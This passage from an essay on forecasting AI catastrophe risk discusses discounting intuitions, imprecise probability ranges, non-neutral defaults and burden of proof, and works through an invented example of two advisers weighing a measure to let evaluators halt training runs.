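Discounting works here only because the baseline stayed fixed. The baseline receives all the weight that the intuition loses, so the more we discount the intuition, the more a mistake in the baseline matters.

The objection's second step is also too sweeping, because some of the judgements people need are similar to ones that have been tested. Superforecasters have used base rates successfully on many short-range questions, so the habit of starting from past cases has a track record, even though no particular reference class for AI catastrophe does. Other inputs, such as the historical record of technologies and METR's measurements of what AI systems can do, need little intuition. Like the person with astigmatism, a forecaster with some mostly reliable information can use it to find mistakes in the rest. The forecaster still has to judge how well a tested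 habit applies to AI, but that is a narrower question than whether humanity will survive.

The reason for doubting a judgement also matters. An optometrist who says that someone's colour vision may be faulty gives a specific reason for doubt, which the patient can't answer by pointing to a chair that looks blue. The 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is likewise a specific reason to distrust dates from that survey. General remarks, such as that anyone might be wrong or that nobody can predict the future, apply equally to the worried, the unworried and every baseline, so they give no reason to move an estimate up or down. People who use them only against forecasts they dislike are applying them unfairly.

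### Giving a range

Forecasters who cannot defend a single number can give an *imprecise probability*, a range or set of probabilities, and update each one in the usual way. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds at both ends, so the range becomes about 0.3% to 43%.

A range represents ignorance more accurately than a point estimate, but choosing its ends again takes judgement. No finite likelihood ratio can narrow a range from 0 to 100%, because it contains probabilities so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely moves them. A forecaster who starts with that range to avoid assuming anything about the risk can therefore never learn anything about it, which is the no-basis objection in numerical form.

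Ranges also make decisions harder. If a precaution is worthwhile above a 2% risk, a range from 0.1% to 20% doesn't settle whether to take it. The forecaster could take it if any probability in the range supports it, or only if every probability does, but either rule amounts to acting on a single number, 20% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

Someone who uses a range of probabilities can even turn down a certain gain. Suppose a fund puts the chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030 between 10% and 80%, and is offered two bets. The first pays $12 million if this happens and loses $10 million if it doesn't. The second pays $12 million if it doesn't happen and loses $10 million if it does. The first looks bad at 10% and the second looks bad at 80%, so the fund refuses both if it only accepts bets that look good across the whole range. Accepting both would have guaranteed $2 million.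 A fund with a single probability would have accepted at least one, because the first is favourable above about 45% and the second below about 55%. The fund could avoid this by considering the bets together, but only if it knows the second is coming.

### Why no default is neutral

One popular default for people who cannot settle on a number is to assume that nothing unusual will happen. This is itself a view, because it depends on what they consider usual. People who think it means that the 2030s will resemble the 2010s will expect AI to change little, while those who think it means that current trends will continue will expect much more change. METR measured a time horizon of about three hours in May 2026. If that doubled every four months, the rate Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in April, then by the middle of 2029 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year.

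The opposite default is to assume that AI is obviously dangerous, because anything much more capable than humans would threaten them. This is also an intuition, and it relies on comparisons, such as to invading species, that nobody has shown to hold for AI.

People also can't stay neutral by giving every outcome 50%. Someone who gives 50% to extinction, 50% to a flourishing future and 50% to something in between has assigned 150% in total. They could give each outcome a third, but those probabilities would change if they split the middle outcome in two.

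People sometimes try to settle the matter by giving the other side the *burden of proof*, the duty to provide evidence before anyone has to change course, but they also have to argue for placing it there. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators make companies show that a medicine is safe because patients cannot easily test it themselves. In both cases, the burden depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on who can best supply the evidence.

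The same considerations apply to AI, but they don't all favour one side. Needless restrictions could delay useful medicines and concentrate power, which is a reason to make regulators justify them. But there is also reason to make developers demonstrate safety, because extinction would be permanent and developers know the most about their own systems. If a precaution loses 2 units of value and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 2%. This threshold is a standard for action and leaves open what to believe, so someone who thinks AI will probably be safe can still support the precaution. Someone who rejects it has to argue that the risk is below 2%, not just that nobody has proved the danger.

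### Two strict discounters

In an invented example, Ines and Karl advise a government on whether outside evaluators should have the power to halt large training runs. They agree that the measure is worthwhile if the risk of an AI catastrophe is above 2%, and they are equally strict about unvalidated intuitions.

Ines starts from the record of past technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity, and sets her default at 0.1%. Karl starts from the fact that nobody has shown how to keep control of something more capable than people, and sets his at 10%. Each has a reason, but neither has a record of outcomes that supports the number. They then hear from an engineer who is convinced that the risk is 15% and an economist convinced that it is 0.01%. They give both convictions the same low weight and give the remaining weight to their own defaults.

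| Weight on each conviction | Ines, averaging log odds | Karl, averaging log odds | Ines, averaging probabilities | Karl, averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 5.5% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.31% | 0.8% | 6% | 8% |

With a weight of 0.1 on each conviction, Ines advises against the measure and Karl advises in favour of it, whichever way they average. If they ignored the engineer and the economist altogether, they would be further apart. With a weight of 0.4, they would both give the same advice, but which advice they gave would depend on the method of averaging.

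Ines and Karl therefore cannot resolve their disagreement by discounting other people's intuitions more heavily. At a weight of 0.1, any default above about 3% supports the measure under both methods, and one below about 0.6% supports it under neither. They would do better to argue about whether the fact that humanity survived steam engines and computers is good evidence about machines that can outthink people, because the answer could move one of their defaults across that range.
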